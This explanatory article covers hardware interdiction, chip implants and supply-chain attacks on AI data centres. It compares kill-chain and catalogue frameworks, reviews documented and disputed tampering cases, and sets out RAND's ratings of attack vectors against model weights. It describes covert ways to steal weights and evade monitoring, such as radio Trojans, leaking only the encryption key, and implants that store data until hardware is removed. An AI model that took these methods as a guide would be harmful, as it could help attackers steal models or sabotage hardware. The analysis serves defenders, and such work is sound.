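# CAPEC, NIST SP 800-161 and MITRE's System of Trust as models of physical and hardware attacks on AI systems

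## What are hardware interdiction and implants, and how does a kill chain describe them?

Hardware interdiction means intercepting equipment between its maker and its user to alter, copy, track or withhold it. An implant is a component, circuit or piece of firmware that someone secretly adds to equipment to serve an attacker. Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts or controls its hardware, below the operating system. Interdiction is one way to add an implant, since a server in a warehouse or on a lorry is out of its owner's sight. A factory worker or chip designer can also add one without intercepting anything.

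Companies that train large AI models have particular reason to worry about hardware interdiction and implants, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that drew on 21 security experts, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich write that a leading model's weights represent hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. They list tampering with hardware before installation among the techniques that defenders neglect, and they expect some attackers to attempt sabotage instead of theft.

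Security teams often describe an intrusion with a kill chain, a model that divides it into ordered steps, each of which a defender may detect or stop. Analysts at Lockheed Martin built the best-known one around attacks that arrived over computer networks. Three other public frameworks deal with tampering, counterfeits and compromised suppliers: CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns; NIST SP 800-161, guidance on managing supply-chain risk; and MITRE's System of Trust, a taxonomy for assessing suppliers and components. Whether they cover altered AI hardware better than a kill chain depends a good deal on when in a server's life the hardware is altered and what the altered part does afterwards.

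### The life of an AI server

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. In *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, written for Intel, Areno (2020) divided the life of a component into seven stages, from concept to deployment. Insiders could do harm at every stage, and the full cycle happens first for the chip, then for the component that carries it, and then for the whole system.

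Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or AMD begin by turning a list of requirements into a model of the circuit's logic, which design software then translates into a physical blueprint. This takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and designers often license ready-made blocks from other vendors. Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain* lists Cadence, Synopsys, Ansys and Siemens among the companies that supply the design software. An attacker could work through any of these companies. Areno describes design tools that secretly add circuitry to a chip, which then works properly until it receives one particular input. Another of Areno's examples is a supplier making a harmless-looking change that later lets someone push the system into an undefined state. Researchers call an implant inside a chip's own circuitry a hardware Trojan.

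The design files then go to a fabrication plant, which prints the circuit onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. A dishonest plant could change the circuit before printing it. It could also make more chips than it reports and sell the surplus, which the designer cannot track. Counterfeits are parts that a seller passes off as something they are not. They include these surplus chips, unauthorised copies, and used chips relabelled as new.

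A different plant usually cuts up the wafer, tests the chips, packages them and tests them again at extreme temperatures and voltages. For an Nvidia H100, packaging includes placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Accelerators read a model's weights from this memory while the model runs. Testing is good at finding defects but much worse at finding deliberate additions. Areno points out that in most cases nobody can try every possible input on a component, and that someone at the test plant could falsify the results.

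Next the manufacturer loads firmware, keys and settings. At this stage an attacker could substitute weak keys or tamper with the electrical fuses that close off sensitive functions before a chip leaves the factory. Firmware gives attackers more opportunities. Areno wrote in 2020 that many devices run their firmware without first checking that it is genuine, so any party that handles the device afterwards could change it.

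Assemblers mount the accelerators, processors, memory and network cards on boards, and the boards in a chassis. They also fit the management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that administrators use to control the server remotely. It runs its own firmware and often has its own network connection, so anyone who alters it can act from below the operating system. Assemblers buy from many suppliers, and Intel's *The Next Security Frontier* cites a factory fire and COVID-19 as examples of events that may force them to substitute parts. Areno notes that a look-alike component with a hidden function easily passes an inspection that is only visual. Its power draw may reveal it once it is running.

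Intel's *Computing System Manufacturing Supply Chain Security* describes how a finished server may pass through several warehouses and shipping companies before it reaches the customer. Interdiction typically happens during this stage. Areno treats transit separately because an attacker can change the machine after the most extensive tests are over, so the factory's test records, though accurate when they were made, no longer describe it. Making the change ranges from fairly simple to extremely complex, depending on the component.

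At the data centre, the operator's staff and contractors unpack the server, connect it and switch it on. Grunewald and Gershovich add that someone could also have tampered with the cables, cooling and power systems by then. Once the server is in place, an attacker may also try a close-access attack, which needs someone or something physically near the equipment. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists direct physical access, portable devices that an intruder leaves behind, and eavesdropping on the signals that equipment leaks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes one published case, the Hermes attack, in which someone with physical access to a GPU extracts an entire model by reading the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server.

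Hardware in an AI data centre keeps changing after deployment, as parts fail and are replaced. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report that hardware in these data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Any of these failures can bring in a technician and a spare part with its own history, and can send a part that has handled model weights out of the building. These repairs are easy to overlook. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, in a report on AI supply chains (GCSCC (2026)), defines a supply chain as running from manufacture to the end user, and Areno's seven stages stop at deployment.

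Recyclers and resellers take over the hardware at the end of its life. Drives may still hold data, an implant may still hold whatever it collected, and chips from scrapped boards can return to the market as new. Areno's list of attacks ends with "fictitious recycling".

A buyer who wants to influence the early stages has to start well before delivery. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is written for data centres that face the most capable states, lists hardware procurement among the requirements that operators must plan years in advance.

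### Four kinds of framework

If a technician finds a server board with a chip that is not on the maker's parts list, the framework that will help depends on what she and her colleagues want to know.

A kill chain gives her the steps of the intrusion in order, which she needs to work out how it unfolded and what the attacker is likely to do next. She can look up other ways of getting such a chip onto a board in a catalogue of attack patterns such as CAPEC, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Each attack pattern is a general description of one way of attacking, with its prerequisites, consequences and mitigations. Control guidance such as SP 800-161 can help her manager decide what the company should do about the next delivery. A control is a safeguard that an organisation should put in place, such as inspecting equipment when it arrives. The purchasing department has to decide whether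 to keep buying from the supplier, and a risk taxonomy such as the System of Trust gives it an ordered set of risk factors, which are reasons for doubting a supplier, a supply or a service.

MITRE ATT&CK comes up in most discussions of kill chains, but strictly speaking it is also a catalogue. It lists the tactics and techniques that analysts have seen attackers use, mainly in network intrusions, and groups the techniques under tactics arranged roughly in the order of an attack. MITRE maps a sample CAPEC entry on tampered equipment to ATT&CK's entry on hardware supply chains. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195.003 Compromise Hardware Supply Chain Mappings* connects the same ATT&CK entry to eleven NIST controls, including component inventories, developer testing and integrity checks on firmware. Someone who starts from an attack can follow these links to a safeguard, but the links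 do not help much in judging whether a particular supplier deserves trust.

### The seven steps, applied to an implant

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) took the idea of a kill chain from US military targeting, where the links are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A failure at any link interrupts the whole chain. The paper's version for intrusions, now known as the Cyber Kill Chain, has seven steps. It was written about email attachments, websites and USB sticks, the most common routes that Lockheed Martin's incident team saw between 2004 and 2010. The steps only loosely describe an implant that someone installs in hardware in transit.

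| Step | In a network intrusion | For an implant fitted in transit | Can the buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Attackers research and choose a target | They learn who has ordered which servers and how these will travel | No |
| 2. Weaponization | They combine a remote-access program with an exploit | They prepare an altered part or altered firmware | No |
| 3. Delivery | They send the result to the target | The carrier delivers the altered server | Yes, as an ordinary delivery |
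| 4. Exploitation | Their code runs, most often through a software flaw | The operator switches the server on | Only if start-up checks cover the altered part |
| 5. Installation | A backdoor gives them a lasting presence | They fit the implant, before step 3 | No |
| 6. Command and control | The machine calls out to the attackers' server and they take over by hand | The implant may call out too | Yes, on a network that the operator monitors |
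| 7. Actions on objectives | They take data, damage it or move to other machines | They take data, or make the hardware fail or give wrong results | Sometimes |

With a hardware implant, installation comes before delivery. The buyer carries out the delivery and exploitation steps for the attacker by accepting the server and turning it on, so no software flaw is needed. Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", so a defender benefits from having many places to intervene, the earlier the better. MITRE (2012) similarly describes the steps before the exploit as the chance to stop an adversary who has yet to gain a foothold. An implant, however, has its foothold before the server is plugged in. The buyer can still inspect the server for tampering on arrival, but this is very different from filtering email, and the kill chain contains no guidance on it.

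Learning from an attack is also harder when it uses a hardware implant. Hutchins and colleagues recommend that analysts who catch an intrusion late work backwards through the earlier steps, because a defender who cannot reconstruct the delivery cannot block the next one. The evidence for a malicious email is on the company's own mail server, but the evidence for an implant is held by factories, warehouses and carriers, which may not have kept any. The analyst needs the component's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and who has held or changed it.

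### How ATT&CK lists hardware attacks

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations" and revises it regularly, releasing version 19 on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October. Version 20 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). In version 19, two entries dealt directly with physical changes to equipment, both under the initial access tactic.

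MITRE's T1200, *Hardware Additions* (2018), covers devices that someone physically connects to a system or network, for example to tap traffic, inject keystrokes or read memory. MITRE calls public reports of attackers doing this "scarce" and gives one example, a group that plugged cheap laptops and small computers into its targets' networks. The remedies are to keep unregistered devices off the network and to block unknown accessories. These suit a device plugged into an office socket, but an implant on the board of a server that the operator has registered would pass the network check.

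T1195.003 comes closer to interdiction. It describes adversaries who manipulate hardware or firmware before the final consumer receives a product, and MITRE warns that the resulting backdoor may be hard to detect and give them a high degree of control. The parent entry, MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), explicitly lists shipment interdiction, along with sales of modified or counterfeit products to legitimate distributors. The hardware entry lists only one mitigation, verifying the integrity of the start-up process.

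In April 2025, the detection advice in MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) still included physically inspecting hardware for signs of tampering. By August 2026, MITRE had replaced this advice with a set of analytics for data that the machine reports about itself: unexpected firmware versions, failed signature checks, changes in the hardware inventory, and failed attestation. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. The analytics should catch crude changes to firmware, but a circuit that leaves the firmware alone and never registers with the operating system would produce none of these signs.

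The entry also leans towards espionage, since its text is about backdoors and control. The European Space Agency's adaptation, *Supply Chain Compromise* (2022), extends it to cover parts that damage a system or make it less reliable. Such sabotage matters for AI hardware as well.

### Do the later steps give an implant away?

Even so, one could argue that the last two steps of the kill chain help detect implants. Most spies need an implant to receive instructions or send data, and either one produces traffic that the system's operator may notice without knowing how the implant got in. MITRE's sample CAPEC entry gives the example of a system that works normally but lets the adversary communicate with it from outside.

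Hutchins and colleagues describe a March 2009 intrusion attempt in which attackers sent Lockheed Martin a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. The analysts had no defence against the flaw itself, but they stopped the intrusion because the attackers had reused an internet address, an encryption method and a backdoor from two attempts earlier that month. An implant maker who reuses a control server runs the same risk, even if the implant itself is well made.

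The size of the weights also helps defenders. Grunewald and Gershovich put the weights of leading models at terabyte scale, which makes them hard to remove covertly, and Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data leaves. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about three months to transfer, which gives defenders time to notice the leak if they are monitoring the right network. Grunewald and Gershovich also warn of theft over the management network, which the management controller uses and which a monitoring team may watch less closely than the main network.

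The argument is weakest for sabotage. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack in which a dishonest foundry or design supplier alters the circuits that multiply and add numbers so that they wear out early. The chip is meant to pass the designer's tests and start making errors later, in use. It would need no instructions and would send nothing out. Strictly speaking, the kill chain covers this, since Hutchins and colleagues include violations of integrity and availability among attackers' objectives. But for the step in which attackers act on those objectives, they suggest audit logs, limits on network service and decoy systems, none of which would explain why an accelerator has begun to make arithmetic errors. In a building where hardware fails every day, staff would probably replace the accelerator without investigating.

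*HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the sabotage between the model and the chip. A manufacturer makes small changes to the weights and adds hardware logic that exploits them. The model does harm only when it runs on that hardware, so it looks clean to inspectors who examine it by itself. The design is for small devices with custom chips, so it shows what is possible in principle more than what an attacker could do to a rack of Nvidia servers. Neither paper reports an attack found in the field.

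An implant could also store what it collects and wait. The sixth step then never happens, because the implant has a fixed task and nobody needs to steer it. Hutchins and colleagues built their model around intruders who work by hand, using malware that "especially requires manual interaction". The seventh step happens when a person carries a failed board out to a repair van or a recycler, which network monitoring can't detect. Storage capacity is not much of an obstacle, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Getting at the weights is probably harder, because the memory that holds them sits in the same package as the accelerator. The useful defences against this kind of implant are rules about what may leave the building and what staff must destroy first.

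The remaining possibility is a channel that the operator does not monitor. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) presents a hardware Trojan that hides weights in a wireless device's normal radio transmissions. A nearby receiver picks up the weights and gradually reconstructs the model. The paper demonstrates this on hardware with four models of different types and sizes. A data-centre server does not normally transmit by radio, so an implant there would need its own transmitter, and the attacker would need a receiver within range, which makes it a close-access attack as well.

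Such a channel is also likely to be slow, which makes weights much harder to steal. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. If the attacker can get the encrypted weights some other way, the implant only has to send the key, and a defence that looks for large transfers will not detect it.

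## Which interceptions and implants are documented, and which are disputed?

A radio Trojan that leaks model weights has so far appeared only in a laboratory demonstration. Spies and criminals have altered other hardware in real attacks, and the evidence ranges from a guilty plea to accusations for which nobody has produced an altered device.

### Guilty pleas, admissions and leaked records

The best-proven case is a fraud in which Onur Aksoy of Miami sold imported network equipment as Cisco's. He ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay, and the equipment came from suppliers in China and Hong Kong, according to the Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Pleads Guilty to Massive Scheme* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *Man who sold counterfeit Cisco networking gear on eBay and Amazon sentenced* describes many of the imports as modified products. Aksoy pleaded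 guilty in June 2023 to mail fraud and to conspiring to traffic in counterfeit goods. In May 2024 he was sentenced to six and a half years in prison, and he agreed to pay Cisco $100 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024).

Some of Aksoy's counterfeit Cisco equipment ended up in classified information systems and in combat operations of the US armed forces, according to CRN's *Cisco Fraudster Must Pay $100M, Serve Jail Time*. He admitted to fraud, and none of the charges concerned spying. But his business ran for years and supplied buyers who had good reason to check where their hardware came from. The equipment entered the supply chain at resale, so this could have happened even if Cisco's own factories were secure.

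The most detailed evidence of interdiction comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, which carried it out. In June 2010, an NSA department head explained the method in an internal article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in a book in May 2014. It describes how the NSA and its partners intercepted servers and routers on their way to a target and diverted them to a secret location. There, staff of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, installed implants that would later contact the agency, then repacked the equipment and put it back in transit. Two photographs show people opening a package and a workstation loading an implant.

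One shipment contained equipment for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment's internet backbone. The implant called back after several months. NSA operators then discovered that the company's mobile network used the same backbone, and they began to collect call records showing who was speaking to whom and where. The first kill-chain step that the Syrians could have noticed on their own network was the sixth, command and control.

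The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had already reported on the practice in December 2013. According to a news agency report in Dawn, the magazine said that the FBI and CIA helped the NSA intercept computers. In the passage that Common Dreams (2013) quotes, agents either loaded malware or installed hardware components. A leaked catalogue of NSA tools (NSA, 2008) also names interdiction as a way to install hardware and software implants on servers. The catalogue is weaker evidence than the Syrian case because it lists what operators could order but doesn't show whether anyone did.

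The NSA has not denied any of this. When *Core Secrets* (Maass and Poitras, 2014) published further documents about its work in the field, the agency replied that it "should come as no surprise that NSA conducts targeted operations". Cisco denied only that it had helped. Its general counsel wrote that Cisco does not work with any government to weaken its products and that governments should not interfere with lawful deliveries.

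Even so, a defender could learn little from the leak about what to look for. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* says that the 2010 article gave no information about specific Cisco products or implant techniques, so its advice was the general advice to harden the network and monitor traffic. Schneier (2015) reported in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Cisco later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses. This should help if the interceptors choose packages by the name on the label, but it does not protect against equipment altered at the factory. The documents also do not reveal how many shipments the NSA intercepted. Maass and Poitras found that a programme whose tasks included supply-chain operations had staff in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, but the documents did not explain what the staff did there.

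The Snowden files also contain less well-supported claims about other countries. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* cites an internal US intelligence page claiming that French spies supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. This claim came from a person with "indirect access". According to the same page, Germany's foreign intelligence service had a few front companies that it would use to reach computer components in the supply chain, but the page names no target. In both cases the spies would be acting as the supplier, so they would not need to intercept a delivery.

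Israel used a supplier in this way in Lebanon. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across the country, most of them belonging to members of Hezbollah, the armed group and political party that had bought them. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation. Gold Apollo, the Taiwanese company whose brand was on the pagers, denied making them and named a Hungarian firm licensed to use the brand. It is less certain who assembled the pagers and where.

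The explosives were already inside the pagers when Hezbollah handed them out, so the tampering happened during manufacture or supply. The attack is strong evidence that a state will put great effort into becoming its target's supplier. It is much weaker evidence about espionage, because the pagers only had to escape suspicion until they exploded, while an implant that steals model weights may have to escape it for years.

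### Trackers in AI servers

US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). They aimed to catch people who divert advanced chips to China in breach of US export rules. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic to Reuters, and five others in the server supply chain said they were aware of it. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips.

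The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case, two of the supply-chain sources described large trackers on the boxes of a shipment of Dell servers, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro machines. None of these people knew who had installed the trackers or where on the route.

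Reuters named none of its sources, and no agency confirmed the story. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and Nvidia declined to comment. Dell said it was "not aware" of any such government initiative. An affidavit in a US smuggling case from August 2025 gives the story some indirect support. It quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker on servers with Nvidia H200 chips. This is good evidence that smugglers feared trackers, but it does not establish that the servers contained one. The tactic is old. Reuters cites a court decision on a 1985 case in which US customs officers, with a search warrant, intercepted a crate at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it.

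The trackers are a mild form of interdiction. They report location, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that they could read a server's memory or alter its calculations. The trackers inside the servers are more worrying for a data-centre operator, because somebody must have opened those machines before the buyer did, possibly with the manufacturer's knowledge. One of Reuters' sources said that investigators sometimes, but not always, tell a company about a tracker and get its consent.

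Smuggling is different from tampering. If someone smuggles a genuine Nvidia server into China through Malaysia, US officials would regard this as a serious breach, but the user still gets the machine exactly as the factory made it.

Smuggling can still make tampering easier. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspect diverted servers for trackers. By the time such a server reaches its user, several people not authorised by the manufacturer may have handled it and perhaps opened it. The user has to trust that they added nothing while removing any trackers, and cannot easily ask the manufacturer for help.

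### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had secretly added microchips to server motherboards made in China and sold by the Californian company Supermicro. The chips allegedly gave Chinese spies access to servers at more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. If the report is correct, these implants were fitted during manufacture, on a much larger scale than any in the NSA documents.

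Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, six of whom it described as current or former senior national security officials. The companies rejected the story at once. In a statement quoted by AIwire (2018), Amazon said it was untrue that its cloud business had known about malicious chips or worked with the FBI on the matter. The Intercept reports that spokespeople for the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the denials, and that two people Bloomberg had quoted by name were sceptical of its conclusions.

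Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, noted that Bloomberg had not produced an affected motherboard (MacRumors, *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain*, 2018). The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought the attack plausible but did not believe the report. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he argued that a photograph of a malicious chip would have appeared by then if someone had put them on motherboards in large numbers. He added that there were easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor.

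Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which quotes a named former FBI official, Jay Tabb. He called the matter a worst-case example of what can happen when manufacturing is not fully supervised, but declined to discuss the details of the FBI's investigation. The article does not accuse Supermicro itself. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary, US officials kept Supermicro servers away from classified networks but often left them unaltered so that China would not realise what they knew.

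Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". The company also quoted the NSA, which stood by its 2018 comments and said it "cannot confirm" the new claims. AppleInsider's *SuperMicro server spy chip story returns, with no more proof than before* objects that the new sources had no first-hand knowledge and had only been "briefed". A briefing is evidence that investigators were worried, but someone who attended one may never have seen a chip or met anyone who had.

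The denials alone do not settle the question, because companies have commercial reasons to deny such a story and intelligence agencies may want to protect an investigation. Bloomberg's account of officials who kept quiet in order to watch the attackers would explain the lack of official confirmation, but it does less to explain why no altered motherboard has surfaced publicly. Owners repair, sell and scrap broken servers, and with so many companies supposedly affected, a suspicious board should have reached someone who was free to publish photographs of it. A few boards may have been altered and the story then exaggerated, but the public evidence does not establish even that.

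### The alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an accelerator it sells in China. The accusation concerns the manufacturer and the design stage, not interception. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely.

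Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A summons like the one China issued to Nvidia is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but it made Nvidia responsible for supplying the relevant materials. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against ever building such features, citing the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption scheme that gave the authorities a way in. Researchers found flaws in the scheme that outsiders could have exploited.

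The regulator was right that American politicians wanted location checks. Reuters reports that the White House and members of both houses of Congress had proposed them. But a proposal to add these checks suggests, if anything, that the chips lack them. No public technical finding supports the accusation, and the two governments were disputing chip exports at the time. Nvidia's denial is also difficult for outsiders to verify, since customers cannot inspect the full circuit of a modern accelerator.

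Attestation would not help a Chinese customer much here. It can confirm that an H20 is running firmware that Nvidia signed, which is useful against a thief or spy who alters the chip in transit. It offers little assurance to a customer who suspects Nvidia, because Nvidia provides the signature.

### How common are these attacks?

An attack gets onto this short list only if somebody discovers it and somebody then makes it public, so we can't infer from the list's length that hardware attacks are rare. If victims discover one attack in twenty and one discovery in ten becomes public, each confirmed case represents 200 attacks. If both fractions are a half, it represents four.

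Nobody has reliable figures for either fraction, but US intelligence agencies thought both were low. In a secret 2009 estimate published by The Intercept, they acknowledged having little information on efforts to compromise supply chains, largely because they lacked the access and technology to detect them reliably. They also cited "the unwillingness of victims and investigating agencies to report incidents". Detection has improved since then, especially for firmware, but judging by Aksoy's customers, ordinary inspection was still not good enough to keep counterfeits out of sensitive systems when he was arrested.

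The known cases are also not a representative sample. The pagers became public because they exploded, and the NSA's interdiction programme because Snowden leaked the documents. Without that leak, the programme might still be unknown, even though its own staff considered it among their most productive. An agency whose files have never leaked will look innocent by comparison, so the record is a poor guide to which countries tamper with hardware most.

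None of this means that the attacks are common. Because such attacks are kept secret, the public record could be empty whether there had been a thousand or none, and several facts suggest that spies usually prefer other methods. The 2009 estimate calls supply-chain operations "difficult and resource-intensive". *Der Spiegel* reported, as quoted by MacDailyNews (2013), that the NSA expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers by the end of 2013, by far the majority of them over the internet. Interdiction was therefore a minor route even for an agency that was good at it. It was not necessarily negligible, since 1% of 85,000 would be 850 computers.

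Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who has found serious firmware flaws, told The Intercept that he was puzzled not to have seen more firmware attacks. He suggested that either the industry is bad at finding them, or attackers save them, along with hardware implants, for a few carefully chosen targets. Both could be true, and the second makes the first more likely, because defenders have few chances to find an implant that is rarely used.

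Altering many boards is much harder to hide than altering a few. Suppose each altered board has one chance in a thousand of ever being discovered and made public, independently of the others. An attacker who alters ten boards then has about a 99% chance of staying hidden, while one who alters 10,000 has less than one chance in 20,000. The real odds are unknown, and boards from the same batch are not independent, but the difference is so large that the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The lack of a single confirmed specimen is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that anyone has put crude implants into tens of thousands of servers, but hardly any reason to doubt that someone has altered a few.

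Companies that train AI models have more to fear from the second kind of attack. Someone who wants one company's weights may need only a handful of altered servers in the right building. Asking who could carry out such an attack, as the research organisation RAND does in its ratings, is more useful than counting known incidents.

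## Which physical and hardware attacks do plans for protecting AI weights name?

The scales that people now use to rate attackers and defences in AI security come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It lists 38 attack vectors (ways to get at a model's weights) and divides attackers into five classes, each matched with a level of defence.

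RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. An OC1 operation is roughly what one person with limited training could do in several days with $1,000. At OC2, a capable professional has several weeks and $10,000. At OC3, ten experienced people have several months and $1 million. OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but already have access. OC4 is the standard work of a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers these countries' few highest-priority operations, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The NSA's interception of Syrian network equipment would probably count as OC4 or above, because it needed a secret workshop and partners who could divert freight.

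The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are numbered to match these classes, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop most OC3 attackers. RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest states.

### How likely is each attack to succeed?

The experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed. A rating of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The first ten rows of the table cover every vector in RAND's categories for physical access and supply chains. The last three come from other categories but can also involve hardware.

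| Attack vector | What it covers | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical access* | | | | | | |
| Direct access to sensitive systems | Reaching a server by breaking in, impersonating someone or working as a cleaner or repairer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Placement of portable devices | Leaving USB sticks or similar devices for staff to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to devices in other locations | Getting at a laptop or phone in a home, hotel or airport | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
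| Evasion of access control systems | Disabling or fooling cameras, alarms and digital locks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of hardware security | Defeating the physical protections of a device built to guard secrets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Entering with trained people who may use violence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Seizing the building by force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
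| *Supply chain* | | | | | | |
| Services and equipment | Compromising anything the company uses, from GPUs to chat software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure | Compromising outside software that the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | Going through a contractor that can see the company's data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *Other categories* | | | | | | |
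| Machine-learning supply chain | Deliberately compromising GPU hardware, training data labels or AI software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Side channels | Inferring secrets from power use, radio emissions or sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Planting microphones or cameras, or tapping cables | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The ratings assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 defences, so they do not show how well the higher levels work. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remain. A 5 for OC5 therefore does not mean that a top state agency has an 80% chance of stealing the weights.

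The ratings describe one attempt, but a state can make several. If an OC4 group has a 30% chance of defeating a protected device on each attempt, it has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

Physical attacks mostly require the resources of a state. Nine of the 38 vectors are rated 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's own text counts eight), and four of those nine are physical. RAND treats a 1 as "likely infeasible", although the rating allows a chance of up to one in five. A company with a very valuable model may not want to ignore a risk of that size.

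RAND rates direct access to servers 3 for criminals and insiders (OC3), the same as for ordinary state operations. Each OC3 rating reflects the class member best able to carry out the attack, in this case probably an insider. Outsiders can also get in. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes. RAND also says a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a poorly protected site at almost no risk to itself.

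### Where does altered hardware fit?

None of the 38 vectors is specifically about interdiction. A server altered in transit would fall under services and equipment, along with office printers, security keys, video-conferencing software and the wiring in the walls. The rating of 4 for OC3 therefore probably reflects how easily a criminal gang could compromise one of the company's many software suppliers. It cannot mean that the gang has a 60% to 80% chance of getting an implant into an AI server.

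RAND's examples for this vector support that reading. Most are attacks on software or online services, such as the SolarWinds hack, which affected Microsoft, Intel and several US government departments. The best example of deliberately weakened hardware is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company, so the spies were again the supplier, and this gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Another example is an allegation about Chinese attacks on computer hardware that closely resembles Bloomberg's disputed story about Supermicro.

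The machine-learning supply chain vector is little better, because it combines altered GPUs with malicious software packages and tampered data labels, and all three of its examples are about software. Its ratings are as high as those for services and equipment, but RAND marks them as liable to change quickly. Most experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

One reason to group so many things together is that a company cannot list every component it depends on. According to the summary of *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the lead author of the 2024 report, computer systems have millions of physical and conceptual components, and an organisation has never heard of around 98% of those in its own infrastructure. The figure is best taken as an illustration, but it explains why a defender might start with broad categories.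 The drawback is that the ratings cannot help a company decide whether to spend its next $100,000 on inspecting servers or on checking software updates.

The ratings are also least reliable for physical access and supply chains, the areas that matter most for hardware, because the experts' answers there varied widely. They broadly agreed about ordinary hacking. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two classes of state attacker. Most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes each rating as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average.

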